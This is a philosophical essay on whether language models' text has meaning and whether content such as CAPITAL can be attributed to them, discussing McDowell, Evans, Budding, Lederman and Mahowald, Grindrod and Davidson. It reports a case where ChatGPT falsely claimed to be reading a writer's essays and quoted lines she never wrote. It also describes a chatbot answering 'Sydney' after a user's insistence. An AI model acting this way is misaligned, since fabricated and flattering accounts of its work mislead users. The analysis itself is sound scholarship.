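McDowell responds that the mere possibility of such Martians does not deprive us of knowledge. A perfect wax lemon would fool anyone who only looked at it, but it does not follow that nobody ever sees that there is a lemon in the bowl. Similarly, a listener can know what her neighbour has said just by hearing it, although she would have been wrong about a Martian who made the same sounds. Heck agrees, but notes that this answers an argument against explaining meaning by speakers' prior thoughts. It does not show that we may assume facts about what sentences mean in a theory of meaning.

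McDowell also denies that understanding people requires predicting them. Understanding what a friend means by "salt" is knowing the rule he is following, which tells us only what he will say if he keeps following it. If he started calling sugar "salt" next year, we would stop understanding him, but that alone would not show that we had misunderstood him before.

The Martian's host at breakfast nevertheless heard the word "salt" just as he would have heard it from another guest. On Smith's account, this is because the host would supply the meaning from his own language in both cases. McDowell would say that the host hears what an English guest means and only seems to hear what the Martian means. On either account, neither the host nor anyone else in his place could tell by listening which of the two was speaking. The host can take what he hears at face value only if the speaker actually shares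 his language.

### When the speaker may not belong to the community

McDowell holds that sharing a language involves more than making matching sounds in matching circumstances. In the 1984 essay he says that members of a linguistic community show one another "a different exterior from that which we present to outsiders". They can do this because they share a practice in which they follow the same rules and can correct one another. He thinks meaning depends on such a practice, and that a solitary person's habits would not be enough.

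McDowell was writing about human beings, so applying his argument to language models extends it. When a chatbot produces the sentence "The meeting has moved to Tuesday", an English reader understands it as readily as if it came from a colleague. If Fodor is right that we cannot help taking familiar words as words, she would do so whether or not the model meant anything, so her experience gives her no reason to count the model as a speaker. In one respect she is worse off than the host at breakfast, who knew that his guest was speaking some language.

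It is not clear what would settle the matter. A defender of chatbots could compare a model's post-training with a child's initiation into a language, since both involve correction by people. An opponent could reply that the child learns her words while sharing meals, errands and games with the people who correct her. McDowell gives no test for deciding between them. He denies that matching behaviour is enough for a community, and Smith complains that McDowell says little about how anyone acquires the knowledge that lets them hear meaning in speech.

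If we doubt that a model shares our practices, we can no longer use McDowell's defence of modesty to justify treating its words as we treat a colleague's. His attack on full-blooded theories does not depend on who is speaking, so it still counts against trying to recover meaning from a record of the model's inputs and outputs alone. Someone who wants to attribute content to the model must then either find independent grounds for treating it as a speaker or produce the kind of description McDowell thought impossible.

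## When relying on linguistic competence is circular

Anyone who attributes content to a language model relies on competence in a language at some point, which is often harmless. Suppose a researcher asks a model for the capitals of forty countries and reads its replies. She finds that one pattern of activations appears whenever the model names a capital, including when it completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris". She concludes that the pattern carries the content CAPITAL. Whether her reasoning is circular depends on whose competence she relies on and whether she uses it to state her conclusion, to explain why it is true, or to support it.

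### Stating, explaining and supporting an attribution

She states her conclusion in English, and readers need the concept CAPITAL to understand it. This requires linguistic competence from her and her readers, not from the model. Similarly, a zoologist who writes that a bee's dance indicates the direction of a field of clover does not imply that the bee knows English. Dummett's full-blooded account of "red" relied on the theorist's concept RED in the same harmless way.

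Someone may then ask why the pattern carries the content CAPITAL rather than some other content or none. Suppose the researcher answers that the model understands the word "capital", and that the pattern appears when the model uses the word with that understanding. This answer relies on the model's competence. It is circular if understanding the word consists, even partly, in having a state with the content CAPITAL, because the understanding would then depend on the content it is supposed to explain. She could break the circle by explaining the model's understanding in another way, such as by how it uses the word. But then the facts about use would explain the content, and she would have to say how.

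The model's replies are only evidence for her conclusion, and evidence for a claim doesn't have to be what makes it true. A thermometer reading is good evidence that the water is hot, but it doesn't heat the water. Similarly, the reply "Paris" could be good evidence that the model has the concept CAPITAL even if the model's output plays no part in giving its states their content.

Her evidence is circular only if counting "Paris" in favour of her conclusion requires her to assume that the model understands "capital", and she has no reason to assume this apart from the conclusion itself.

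She can avoid the assumption by treating "Paris" only as the string that English speakers would accept here. She can then ask what best explains why the model produces acceptable strings for forty countries, however she words the question. If she can rule out memorised phrases and other simple explanations, she may have a case that the model has a state with the content CAPITAL. Or she can make the assumption and support it independently, with tests of the model's understanding that do not use the word "capital".

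If a researcher wants to know, as Smolin and Wilder do, how strongly a model believes that a patient has kidney disease, she can assume that the model understands "kidney", because she isn't trying to prove that it does. A reply that would be circular evidence for a claim about the model's concepts can therefore still be good evidence for a claim about its beliefs.

### The circularity argument

Dummett's complaint about modest theories concerned human speakers. Extended to language models, it becomes an argument about any method that a researcher might use to explain a model's understanding:

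1. The method must treat the model's inputs and outputs as sentences that are meaningful in the model's own use.
2. Treating them as meaningful in the model's own use presupposes that the model understands them.
3. The model's understanding is what the researcher wanted to explain.

It follows that the method does not explain the model's understanding.

The argument needs the words "in the model's own use" in premise 1. The sentences in a phrasebook are meaningful, although the phrasebook does not understand them. If premise 1 said only that the model's sentences mean something in English, premise 2 would not apply to them, and the conclusion would not follow. But including these words makes premise 1 a stronger claim, which is easier to deny.

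The conclusion is also narrow, since the model may still understand something and people who attribute beliefs to it may still be right. Proof that models understand language would not refute the argument, because it would only show that the assumption was true.

Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, find it hard to maintain that the most advanced models do not understand language at all. They argue that learning from strings of words does not mean that models can represent only strings. For example, to turn "The girl who is reading can swim" into a question, an English speaker moves "can" to the front because it belongs to the main clause. A learner who went by word order alone would move "is", which comes first. Earlier networks learned the word-order rule, but later models trained on the same data with a different objective learned the rule that depends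 on clauses. Futrell and Mahowald also cite studies that found evidence of this kind of grammatical structure in models' internal states. If they are right, a researcher has good grounds for assuming that a model is competent. She still has to explain what its competence consists of, and a grasp of clauses is only a small part of understanding what "capital" means.

### What it would take to deny each premise

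Someone who denies premise 1 must describe the model without treating its text as meaningful in its own use. She might describe the text as strings of tokens, or describe the model's activations and their causes, and then derive content from that description. She has to show that the description determines whether a pattern carries the content CAPITAL or LARGEST CITY, for example, even though the two often pick out the same place. McDowell would expect her to fail, because he thought describing speech without mentioning its content leaves out what makes the speech rational.

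Someone who denies premise 2 holds that a sentence can be meaningful in the model's use even if the model does not understand it, perhaps because English speakers have already given the words their meanings. She must also show that the meaning of the text reveals something about the model's own states, and not only about English.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* offers an argument that supports premise 2. In its example, Sita mistakes a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what the object is and naturally takes her to mean the sports equipment. According to the paper, most people would judge that what Sita said is false. If so, her intention helps to settle what "bat" means when she says it, even though her listeners had good reason to interpret her differently. The paper extends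 the point to words in general. "Boot" means footwear in Canadian English but can mean the luggage space of a car in British English, and the speaker's intention determines which convention applies. The paper then argues that models lack the required intentions and that their outputs therefore have no meaning. Premise 2 needs only the link between meaning and the speaker's state of mind, which a person can accept while believing that models do have intentions.

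In another case from the same paper, Sita overhears the remark about the bat without knowing which kind the speaker meant, and later reports, "Someone said that a bat is stuck in the window." The first speaker's intention determines what her report means, even if Sita doesn't know what that is. A defender of chatbots could say that a model likewise defers to the people who wrote its training text. But Sita understands the rest of her sentence and intends to pass on what she heard. A model that deferred for every word would be a much more extreme case, and according to the paper, even Sita's kind of deference is rare for ambiguous words.

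The remaining reply is to deny premise 3. An evaluator may want to know whether a model believes that a war has broken out without wanting to explain how it understands "war". She can use a modest theory and leave the explanation of the model's competence to others. Anyone who defends this reply must show that the competence can be explained without assuming content again, since otherwise the reply only postpones the problem. They must also show that the mechanism given in the explanation accounts for the same competence that the modest theory describes.

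### Why speakers need not believe the axioms

The modest theory could be a truth theory like the one for "Moses slept". Wright (1986) says in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* that philosophers hoped such theories would help to explain how speakers can understand a potential infinity of sentences with finite abilities, learn a language in a finite time, and understand sentences they have never met. Because these questions are about actual speakers, a truth theory can help to answer them only if something in the speakers corresponds to its axioms.

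The axioms could fit what speakers do even if speakers did not know them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* gives the example of a cyclist rounding a corner. Complicated equations describe her movements correctly, but she does not need to know them to keep her balance.

One proposal is that speakers believe the axioms without being aware of it. Gareth Evans argued against this with an example that Wright retells. A rat avoids a food that once made it ill. Saying that the rat believes the food is poisonous adds nothing to the fact that the food made it ill and it now avoids it. A person with the same belief might keep the food away from her family, give it to an enemy, or take a little more each day to build up resistance, depending on what else she believes and wants. Wright adds that we might begin to take the rat's belief seriously if it kept its young away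 from the food and put some in the experimenter's tea.

A speaker's relation to an axiom is more like the rat's relation to the food. If she knows, only in the sense that the truth theory requires, that "Moses" denotes Moses, that knowledge shows only in how she interprets sentences containing "Moses". Nobody can name a desire that would lead her to use the knowledge for another purpose. Wright suspects that this objection is decisive.

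The objection helps anyone who denies premise 3. If competence consisted of beliefs about what words mean, an explanation of it would start from states that already have content. Evans instead took the axioms to describe the speaker's dispositions, and he called having them tacit knowledge.

### Ten names and ten predicates

Evans (1981) explained his proposal in *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* with a small language. It has ten names ("a", "b" and so on) and ten predicates ("F", "G" and so on). Each sentence combines one predicate with one name, so there are 100 sentences. If "a" names John and "F" is true of bald things, then "Fa" is true if and only if John is bald.

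A theorist can describe the language sentence by sentence, with 100 axioms that each give one sentence's truth condition. She can also describe it word by word, with ten axioms for what the names denote, ten for what the predicates are true of, and one for how a name and a predicate combine. These 21 axioms yield the same truth conditions as the 100, so a person who understood every sentence would fit both theories. The linguist Noam Chomsky credited speakers with tacit knowledge of grammar. Quine argued against him that nothing in such a person's behaviour could show which set of rules was guiding her.

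Evans answered by saying what it would take for a speaker to have tacit knowledge of a single axiom. In slightly simplified form, she tacitly knows that "a" denotes John if and only if she has a disposition of this kind:

Suppose she tacitly knows that a predicate P is true of an object just when the object meets a condition C. If she hears P combined with "a", she judges that the sentence is true if and only if John meets C. This holds for any P and C.

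Her tacit knowledge of "F" is a matching disposition. When she hears "F" combined with any name that she tacitly knows to denote a certain object, she judges that the sentence is true if and only if that object is bald.

By a disposition Evans meant an underlying state of the speaker that causes her to react as she does. On the sentence-by-sentence theory she has 100 separate states, while on the word-by-word theory she has twenty, one for each word. On the word-by-word theory, two states help to cause her understanding of any given sentence, and each state helps to cause her understanding of ten sentences.

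Evidence about how speakers learn and lose a language could decide between the theories. If the word-by-word theory is right, a learner who has heard "a" and "F" only in other sentences should understand "Fa" the first time she hears it. Similarly, a speaker who loses the state for "a" through forgetting, illness or injury should lose all ten sentences containing "a" together, and one who also loses the state for "F" should lose 19 in all, because "Fa" contains both words. If she instead had a separate state for each sentence, she could lose any one sentence and keep the rest. Evans thought an account of the speaker's brain would be decisive, but Wright replies that the evidence about learning and loss would determine which account of the brain we accept.

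Martin Davies turned this test into a general condition. When a theory derives several results from one axiom, he asks whether a single causal factor in the speaker helps produce all the corresponding responses. He calls this a causal common factor, and he calls a process that has one causally systematic with respect to that pattern of responses. The condition is not stated in terms of brains, so in principle it also applies to machines.

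One difficulty Wright raises for Evans's version is that the word-by-word theory has 21 axioms, but Evans mentions only 20 states. No state corresponds to the axiom for combining names with predicates, because anyone who has the 20 dispositions already combines names and predicates correctly. Wright concludes that Evans has not explained what the axioms describe. A theorist could reduce the axioms to 20 by building the combining rule into the axioms for either the predicates or the names, but evidence about which sentences speakers lose together would not favour either version. A patient who kept every word but could no longer combine any of them would be a reason to bring back the separate axiom.

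The definitions also depend on each other. Evans defines tacit knowledge of a name in terms of tacit knowledge of predicates, and vice versa. Wright grants that this reflects something true about words, since to understand a name is to understand sentences containing it, provided one understands the rest of the sentence. But he thinks we should be able to say what a disposition is without mentioning other dispositions that we can define only in terms of it. This is less of a problem for Davies's condition, because an observer can look for whatever causal factor the ten sentences with "a" share before deciding what to call it.

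Wright would approach speakers as an engineer might approach a homing pigeon. To explain how pigeons get home, we could write a program that takes the signals available to a pigeon and produces a direction of flight, and then find out how the bird embodies something like it. Nobody would suppose that the pigeon believed the program, and its states would not have to match the program's instructions one to one. Wright admits that it is unclear what it means for a system to embody information. The task is reversed for a language model, because engineers already have a device that handles the sentences but lack a description of the program.

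### Budding's application to language models

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can have tacit knowledge in Davies's sense, which she places between explicit knowledge and mere conformity to a rule. A question-answering program has explicit knowledge if it stores the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" and looks it up. An image classifier that tells cats from dogs conforms to the rule that animals with pointed ears are cats, but it may conform just as well to a rule about slit pupils. The classifier's response to a picture of an animal with floppy ears and slit pupils could show which rule fits its behaviour better, but not which internal structure produces that behaviour.

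Budding illustrates Davies's account with a small imaginary network that answers "Paris" or "Berlin" to prompts about tourist attractions, such as "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to". The account sets three conditions. The inputs and outputs must represent something. A causal common factor must handle the prompts that concern the same fact, such as where the Eiffel Tower is. These prompts must also share some physical property that leads the network to process them with that factor. A network that had memorised each prompt separately would give the same answers to those prompts but fail the causal condition.

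Davies doubted that neural networks could meet the condition requiring a shared physical property. In the networks he discussed, "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee" produce somewhat different patterns of activation, so no single pattern marks "coffee". Budding proposes a weaker condition, which only requires inputs with similar meanings to produce activations that are close together. There is good reason to relax the requirement, because under Davies's condition a network that recognised "coffee" by similar but not identical patterns would have no more tacit knowledge than one that had memorised each phrase, even though the first could handle new phrases.

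Language models may not need as much leniency as Budding gives them, because a token starts out with the same list of numbers wherever it occurs. Prompts that name the Eiffel Tower therefore begin with something in common, although prompts that only describe it may not. The weaker condition also needs a limit on how far apart two inputs may lie, because without one it is hard to say what would count as failing the condition.

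As evidence that a model meets the causal condition, Budding cites experiments in which Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022) edited the language model GPT-J. They disrupted the model's activations until it gave a wrong answer, then restored them piece by piece to see which ones brought back the right answer. This pointed to certain parts of the middle layers. They then changed the weights there so that the model would, for example, place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. If one causal factor underlies the model's answers about the tower's location, such an edit should change those answers however someone words the question, but not the model's answers about where other landmarks are. Budding reports that the edits largely did both. After an edit that moved the tower to Berlin, the model wrote that one passes the Brandenburg Gate on the way to it.

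Budding calls this evidence compelling but preliminary. Some edits failed to carry over to other wordings, and some changed unrelated answers. One reason may be that the same parts of a network often contribute to several processes, so a factor for one fact may not have clear boundaries. Peter Hase and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiments and found that edits in other places worked about as well as edits in the places the restoration method had picked out. The method may therefore not reliably find the common factor. Budding suggests that the factor may be spread over several layers, or that several layers may do similar work. The edits show that changing the model in one place can affect many related answers, but they do not show that the model normally uses that place to produce all those answers.

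Budding also sets aside whether "knowledge" is the right word. Knowing the capital of France would ordinarily require some concept of France and of a capital, but tacit knowledge may not involve concepts at all. In Cursor's *ChatGPT knows a lot, but does it have real knowledge?*, an article from her university's news site, she acknowledges that tacit knowledge is a limited form of knowledge.

### Whether the test explains concepts

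The causal factors in Budding's example correspond to facts, unlike the states in Evans's, which correspond to words. One factor handles prompts about where the Eiffel Tower is, and another handles prompts about the Brandenburg Gate. A model with a separate factor for every fact would meet her causal condition, but it would resemble a speaker who fits the 100-axiom theory, except that it would recognise each sentence in several wordings. Editing one fact usually leaves the others unchanged, as we would expect in such a model. The Berlin edit is better evidence of reusable parts, because the model combined the tower's new location with something else it had learned about Berlin.

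To apply Evans's test to CAPITAL, a researcher would need to find a component that helps produce answers about the capitals of France, Peru and Japan. Damaging it should disrupt all of these answers but not answers about the same countries' rivers and currencies. A model that had just read a few sentences about a newly founded country should also be able to answer questions about that country's capital, as a learner in Evans's example understands "Fa" the first time. Such results would support the claim that one component recurs across many cases, which the generality constraint requires of a concept.

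Evidence that a component helps to cause understanding would not show what the component is about. Wright's most important objection to Evans concerns this gap. Suppose we learn that a single state helps to cause a speaker's understanding of all ten sentences with "a". We could keep the 100-axiom theory and add this fact to it. That would describe the same causal structure without claiming that the state is about John, so the evidence gives us no reason to prefer axioms about what the names denote.

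Suppose we change Evans's example so that "b" names Harry, and a theorist swaps the two names, so that her axioms say that "a" denotes Harry and "b" denotes John. Her theory has as many axioms as the correct one and combines them in the same way. Both theories predict that speakers will learn and lose sentences in the same groups, so evidence from learning and loss cannot distinguish them. We can reject the swapped theory because speakers who hear "Fa" judge it true if and only if John, not Harry, is bald. Evans's definition mentions this judgement, and nobody can make it without being able to think about John and about baldness. His account therefore explains how a speaker's understanding is divided among her words, but it is still modest in Dummett's terms, because it takes for granted the thoughts that those words express.

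For a language model, we cannot cite a judgement about John or about France without first attributing content to the model. Budding avoids this by taking the meanings of the inputs and outputs from English, whose words refer to things by convention. Following Davies, she does not require the causal factors inside the model to have their own meanings. Her account therefore does not presuppose that the model understands its text, and in effect it denies premise 1. But English determines which prompts are grouped together as being about the Eiffel Tower and which as being about the Brandenburg Gate. A causal factor that matches this grouping explains why the model treats the prompts in a group alike. For the factor to be about the Eiffel Tower, either the conventional meaning of the words must somehow extend to the model's own states, or the factor's causes and effects must give it that content.

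## Whether a model's text already has meaning

An English speaker who reads "Madrid is the capital of Spain" in a chatbot's reply knows what the sentence means, even if she doubts that the chatbot understands anything. This suggests a reply to the circularity argument. If a model's sentences have their ordinary public meaning whether or not the model understands them, a researcher can read them without assuming that the model has linguistic competence.

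Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, argue that chatbots' text has public meaning. They call meaning "a low bar". People usually intend to communicate something, but what they say can differ from what they have in mind, and Stone and Stojnić use social conventions and the mechanics of language production to explain what people's words mean. They think the same theory already applies to chatbots, without assuming that chatbots have minds. They set aside whether a chatbot that writes "Madrid is the capital of Spain" itself means that.

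Their main example is a 2025 conversation in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. ChatGPT praised an essay that it had not retrieved. When she asked whether it was reading her work, it replied that it was reading "every word", and it quoted lines she had never written. We can call these replies flattery or fabrication only if we read them in their ordinary sense. A sceptic could answer that we only treat the replies as if they had meaning, so the example shows that our criticism of chatbots assumes their replies have meaning but does not prove that they do.

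### Copying and recombining human words

Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, explain how a machine without beliefs or intentions could produce meaningful text. Suppose a page from a biography blows into a malfunctioning photocopier, which copies the sentence "Shakespeare was born in 1564". Nobody meant to make the copy, but the name on it still refers to Shakespeare because a causal chain connects it to the biographer's words. Lederman and Mahowald call such meaning derivative. If the wind happened to blow sand into the shape of the same sentence, no such chain would exist, and the marks would mean nothing.

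Language models also write sentences that nobody has written before, so copying cannot be the whole explanation. Lederman and Mahowald approach these sentences through simpler programs. A program that picks single words at random from human texts copies each word along with its meaning. But if it printed "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the word order would be due to chance, and the sentence as a whole would mean nothing. Another program takes a human sentence and replaces the name. It might print "Plato was born in 1564". This sentence is false, but it has meaning because the program reliably keeps the structure of the original.

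A sentence can be grammatical but meaningless, as in "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail." Lederman and Mahowald therefore require the process that produces a text to be sensitive to intelligibility. A string is intelligible if someone could understand it by the conventions of English. As a rough test, they ask what a model would produce if its training text were different. Models trained on intelligible text produce mostly intelligible text, but they would produce gibberish if trained on gibberish.

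*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* objects that models are sensitive only to statistical patterns that accompany intelligibility. If a community's language had the grammar of English but its words meant quite different things, and its texts had the same statistics as ours, a model trained on those texts would end up with the same weights and produce the same strings.

This example does not refute Lederman and Mahowald, since the training text is intelligible in both cases, though in different languages. A photocopier also makes the same marks whichever of the two languages the original is in, and its copies are still meaningful. But the example shows that we can learn little about a model's internal states from the meaning its text inherits, because the two models would be identical inside even though their sentences would mean different things.

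### A name nobody has used before

Lederman and Mahowald also describe a case that their account does not cover. They asked ChatGPT to choose a real historical figure, invent a new name for that person and state some facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but it cannot have inherited this reference if nobody had called him that before.

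In a second case, a model draws a new picture out of typed characters, names the picture's parts and uses those names to describe it. Lederman and Mahowald think this case is even clearer, since the picture did not exist until the model produced it.

Lederman and Mahowald consider whether human intentions could fix what a new name refers to. The people who rate a model's answers in post-training might supply these intentions, but Lederman and Mahowald expect that models without this training could also do the task. The developers might supply them, just as a thermometer's makers intend its numbers to refer to temperatures, including ones nobody has thought about. But two teams could build the same model, one as a chatbot and the other to measure how probable sentences are, and it would be odd if only the first team's model produced names that refer. The user might intend the name to refer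 to whoever best fits the story, but a random generator could produce the same prompt.

The remaining possible source of the text's meaning is its readers, whom Lederman and Mahowald consider the most promising. On one such view, text has the meaning that lets an interpreter learn the most from it. But suppose a species of frog evolved to croak only before rain, with a sound like the English word "rain". Listeners could learn about the weather from the frog, yet it would not be speaking English.

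The objections about developers and users rely on intuitions about unusual cases. Someone who doubts that a randomly prompted model would refer to Robespierre can still say that the user's intention fixes the reference in an ordinary conversation.

The rest of the story might also determine what "Marion Starlight" refers to. Phrases such as "the Committee of Public Safety" have inherited meanings, so the name could refer to whoever the story describes. However, much of the description also fits Robespierre's ally Saint-Just, who was born in the same century, sat on the same committee and was guillotined on the same day. If a person had written the story with Robespierre in mind, the name would refer to Robespierre even if some details fitted Saint-Just better. For the model, we need something that plays the same role as having Robespierre in mind.

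One candidate is the information the model stored from human texts about Robespierre. If this information caused the model to produce the story, the new name might inherit its reference through the old one. A researcher could test this by editing the information, as in the experiments with the Eiffel Tower, and checking whether the story changed. She would then rely on both the model's internal states and the public meaning of its words.

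Another candidate is what the model writes next. If the user asks who Starlight was and the model answers "Robespierre", the answer ties the new name to an old one. But the program often picks tokens partly at random, so a second run from the same point might produce "Saint-Just". In that case, it would be better to say the name had no definite reference when it first appeared.

The picture may be easier in this respect. If the text says that the tallest tree is called Oswin, the older words "the tallest tree" single out one part of the picture. That leaves the question of whether someone or something that does not intend to name anything can introduce a name. On the standard theory, from the philosopher Saul Kripke, it cannot.

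The problem disappears if models have intentions, which Lederman and Mahowald take as some evidence that they do. They are also somewhat sympathetic to the view that the new names don't refer but the rest of the text is meaningful. That view makes little difference to a researcher who only wants to read "Paris" or "capital". If she instead says that "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre because the model intends it to, she cannot then use that reference as independent evidence that the model can think about him.

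### Whether literal meaning requires an intention

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* denies that even familiar words have meaning when a model produces them. It argues as follows:

1. An expression has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has intentions and other attitudes that determine this meaning.
2. Language models do not have the required attitudes.

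It follows that their outputs have no literal meaning.

These attitudes don't have to be conscious. On the paper's account, Sita intends "bat" to refer to the animal if a thought containing her concept of the animal leads her to say the word. A model has nothing comparable, according to the paper, because it represents "bat" by the same list of numbers in either sense. The same kind of network can also process sequences of amino acids, and nothing about the numbers it uses shows that they stand for words.

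The point about "bat" holds only for the first step of processing, because attention then adjusts the numbers representing the word based on the words around it. A model could therefore have different activations for the two kinds of bat. This removes one reason for saying that a model could not have intentions, though it does not show that it has them.

Other critics reject premise 1. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a speaker can use a name meaningfully because she belongs to a community that uses it. Suppose Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and tells her teacher so. Gödel proved it, so Lucy's claim is false, but it is still about Peano, even though she knows nothing else about him. A model that learned the name from human texts might refer to him in the same way.

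*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* replies that Lucy must at least intend to use the name as her source did. In Kripke's own example, someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is not using it to talk about the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen think any such intention would have to be very slight. They admit that they see no clear argument either way on whether models can have it.

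Steffen Koch also relies on Kripke's theory, on which a name refers through a chain of speakers going back to when someone first gave the name to its bearer. Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, reports that Koch distinguishes two ways of understanding the intention this requires of a speaker. On the first, she must explicitly intend to use "Obama" as her source did. On the second, she need only have no intention of using it differently, so a system with no intentions at all would automatically meet the condition.

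Green prefers a third version, in which the speaker must have the intention but need not be aware of it. If a woman who had often mentioned Obama said she had never intended to refer to anyone, we would start to doubt that she had been referring to him. This example is a good reason to reject the second version for people, and it makes Koch's argument depend on whether models have unconscious intentions. Green adds that a theory of reference would not explain words such as "every" and "not".

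Green's own argument uses the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea of a phatic act, which is producing words as words of a particular language, in a way that is sensitive to its grammar. Green can say "Mbwa anabweka", a Swahili sentence about a dog barking, without knowing what it means. If he treats "mbwa" as a noun and "anabweka" as a verb, he has uttered a Swahili sentence, which may be true. Dust that settles in the shape of those letters contains no words, because grammar had no influence on how it fell. Green thinks language models are sensitive enough to grammar to perform phatic acts, and that the words they produce therefore have their standard meanings.

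This argument works less well for ambiguous words. The standard meanings of "bat" include the animal and the sports equipment, and grammar can't distinguish them because the word is a noun in both senses. A defender can reply that the conversation makes clear which one is meant. If a user asks whether any mammals can fly and the model mentions a bat, only the animal makes sense.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* agrees that readers will think of the animal, but says they do so by pretending that a competent speaker produced the sentence. It calls the result ersatz meaning. In cases like this one, the two sides agree on how to read the sentence but disagree about whether it has a meaning or readers supply one.

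One could also reject the argument by saying that words get their meanings from their role in reasoning. Someone who understands "and" can move from two statements to their conjunction, and from the conjunction back to either statement. On this view, a model that follows these rules means *and* by "and". The paper answers that an electrical circuit can follow the same pattern with "on" and "off" in place of "true" and "false". The rules define "and" only if the sentences it joins can already be true or false. This is a good reply to anyone who starts from "and" alone, but not to someone who thinks those sentences have already inherited their meanings from human text.

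### Using a language without creating it

In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) claims that models use language meaningfully, which is a stronger claim than Green's. He doubts that pre-training on next-token prediction meets the conditions for having mental states with content. But he thinks using words meaningfully requires less, because speakers rely on a language that already exists. Even if people needed intentions to establish the language's conventions, later users may be able to follow those conventions without having the same intentions.

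Grindrod's first argument adapts Gareth Evans's account of names. Evans held that a community maintains a body of information about the bearer of each name. Producers, who deal with the bearer directly, add to this information. Consumers use the name by drawing on what producers have supplied, as everyone alive today does with "Aristotle". Grindrod counts language models as consumers because they have stored a great deal of information associated with names and can rephrase and expand on it when asked. Unlike people, they are never producers.

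Evans also required a speaker to intend to take part in a particular naming practice. Grindrod drops this condition, so he needs another way to determine which practice a use of a name belongs to when several people share that name. He suggests that later conversation might determine it, but different runs might continue differently, as with "Marion Starlight".

Grindrod's second argument relies on the philosopher Ruth Millikan, who holds that words survive because their effects benefit both speakers and hearers. The function of a declarative sentence, for example, is to give hearers beliefs. What a word means on a given occasion depends on this history, not on what the speaker is thinking. According to Grindrod, a word's function must also help to explain why it appeared on that occasion. This condition is met when a model produces a word, because the function shaped how people used the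 word and the model learned from that use. It is not met when an ant happens to trace the word in sand.

A program that predicts each word only from the one before it also learns from how people use words. Grindrod thinks its analysis of their usage is too shallow to count, but this makes its difference from a language model one of degree, and he doesn't say how deep the analysis must be. He also admits that models have little access to the gestures, tone of voice and shared surroundings that can help determine what a word like "that" refers to.

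### From what a sentence means to what the model grasps

If any of these defences of public meaning succeeds, a researcher may read "Madrid is the capital of Spain" as a true sentence about Madrid without assuming that the model understands it. If none succeeds, she can still read it as if a competent speaker had written it. Either way, she has not yet attributed anything to the model.

A sentence can mean more than its producer understands. Green's Swahili sentence may be true even though he has no idea what he has said. In Guinzburg's conversation with ChatGPT, the model's claim to be reading every word had a clear meaning and was false, but we cannot tell from its meaning whether the model believed it, was lying, or had no view about it.

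To get from the sentence to the concept CAPITAL, the researcher needs a further premise:

1. The model's sentence "Madrid is the capital of Spain" means that Madrid is the capital of Spain.
2. The model produced this sentence because it has states of its own with the contents that the sentence's words express.

The model therefore has a state with the content CAPITAL, which it needs in order to have the concept. Attributing a belief also requires showing that one of the model's states has the content of the whole sentence, and that the model takes this content to be true rather than merely reciting or supposing it.

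The first premise does not support the second, because when a photocopier copies the sentence, only the first is true. The two models with identical weights raise another difficulty. Their sentences mean different things, so if the second premise were true of both models, their internal states would have different contents even though the models are the same inside. Some philosophers accept that content can depend on history in this way, but they would have to explain how a word's history gives content to a state inside a model.

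Grindrod's consumers come closer to satisfying the second premise than a photocopier does, because they have stored information and can use it flexibly. But his evidence for this is how models answer questions, not just that their answers have meaning. The second premise is a claim about why the model produced its sentence. A researcher could test it by checking whether the model also rejects "Barcelona is the capital of Spain" and draws the right conclusions when a story moves the government to Seville.

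## Interpreting a model from its behaviour or from all the physical facts

Donald Davidson's radical interpreter has to work out what a speaker of an unknown language means and what he believes, knowing neither at the start. Her method would avoid the circularity argument for a language model if she could identify the model's contents without first assuming that the model understands its text.

### Solving for belief and meaning together

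In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), Davidson limits the interpreter to evidence that someone who does not understand the language could collect, which excludes detailed information about the speaker's beliefs and intentions. This seems to create a circle, which Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas describe in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*. The interpreter needs to know what the speaker believes to find out what his sentences mean, and needs to know what they mean to find out what he believes. If a man looks out of the window at the rain and says "Piove", he may mean that it is raining and be right, or mean that it is sunny and be wrong.

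Davidson's interpreter gets out of the circle in four steps:

1. She notes which sentences the man holds true and in what circumstances. He accepts "Piove" when it is raining near him and rejects it when it is not.
2. She assumes that he is mostly right about his surroundings and that his beliefs mostly fit together. Davidson called this assumption the principle of charity.
3. She looks for a truth theory that makes most of the sentences he holds true come out true by her own lights. On this theory, "Piove" is true if and only if it is raining near the speaker.
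4. She attributes the beliefs that these meanings imply, and revises meanings and beliefs together as she learns more. If he says "Piove" when a sprinkler wets the window, she can put it down to a false belief.

Solving for two unknowns together is not circular in itself. The equation x + y = 10 does not determine x, but adding x − y = 2 gives x = 6 and y = 4. In interpretation, charity provides the second constraint. Davidson thought an interpreter could not do without it, and Avramides (2025), in *Charity Goes Deep*, counts this among the things we learn from him. If every theory made a person's sentences mostly false or contradictory, the interpreter would have no reason to think that the person was speaking a language.

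The equations may still have more than one solution. Davidson could accept this because he thought concepts such as belief serve only to make sense of what people do. Ludwig objects that we also apply these concepts to ourselves without observing our own behaviour. If that shows that believing something is more than fitting a pattern, two conflicting theories cannot both be right, even if the evidence supports them equally.

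### One question in three contexts

Suppose an interpreter has records of three conversations in which someone asked the same chatbot "What is the capital of Australia?" In the first, the user asked nothing else, and the chatbot answered "Canberra". In the second, the user had told it to play a quiz contestant who falls for every trick question, and it answered "Sydney". In the third, the user had insisted that her teacher said it was Sydney, and the chatbot also answered "Sydney".

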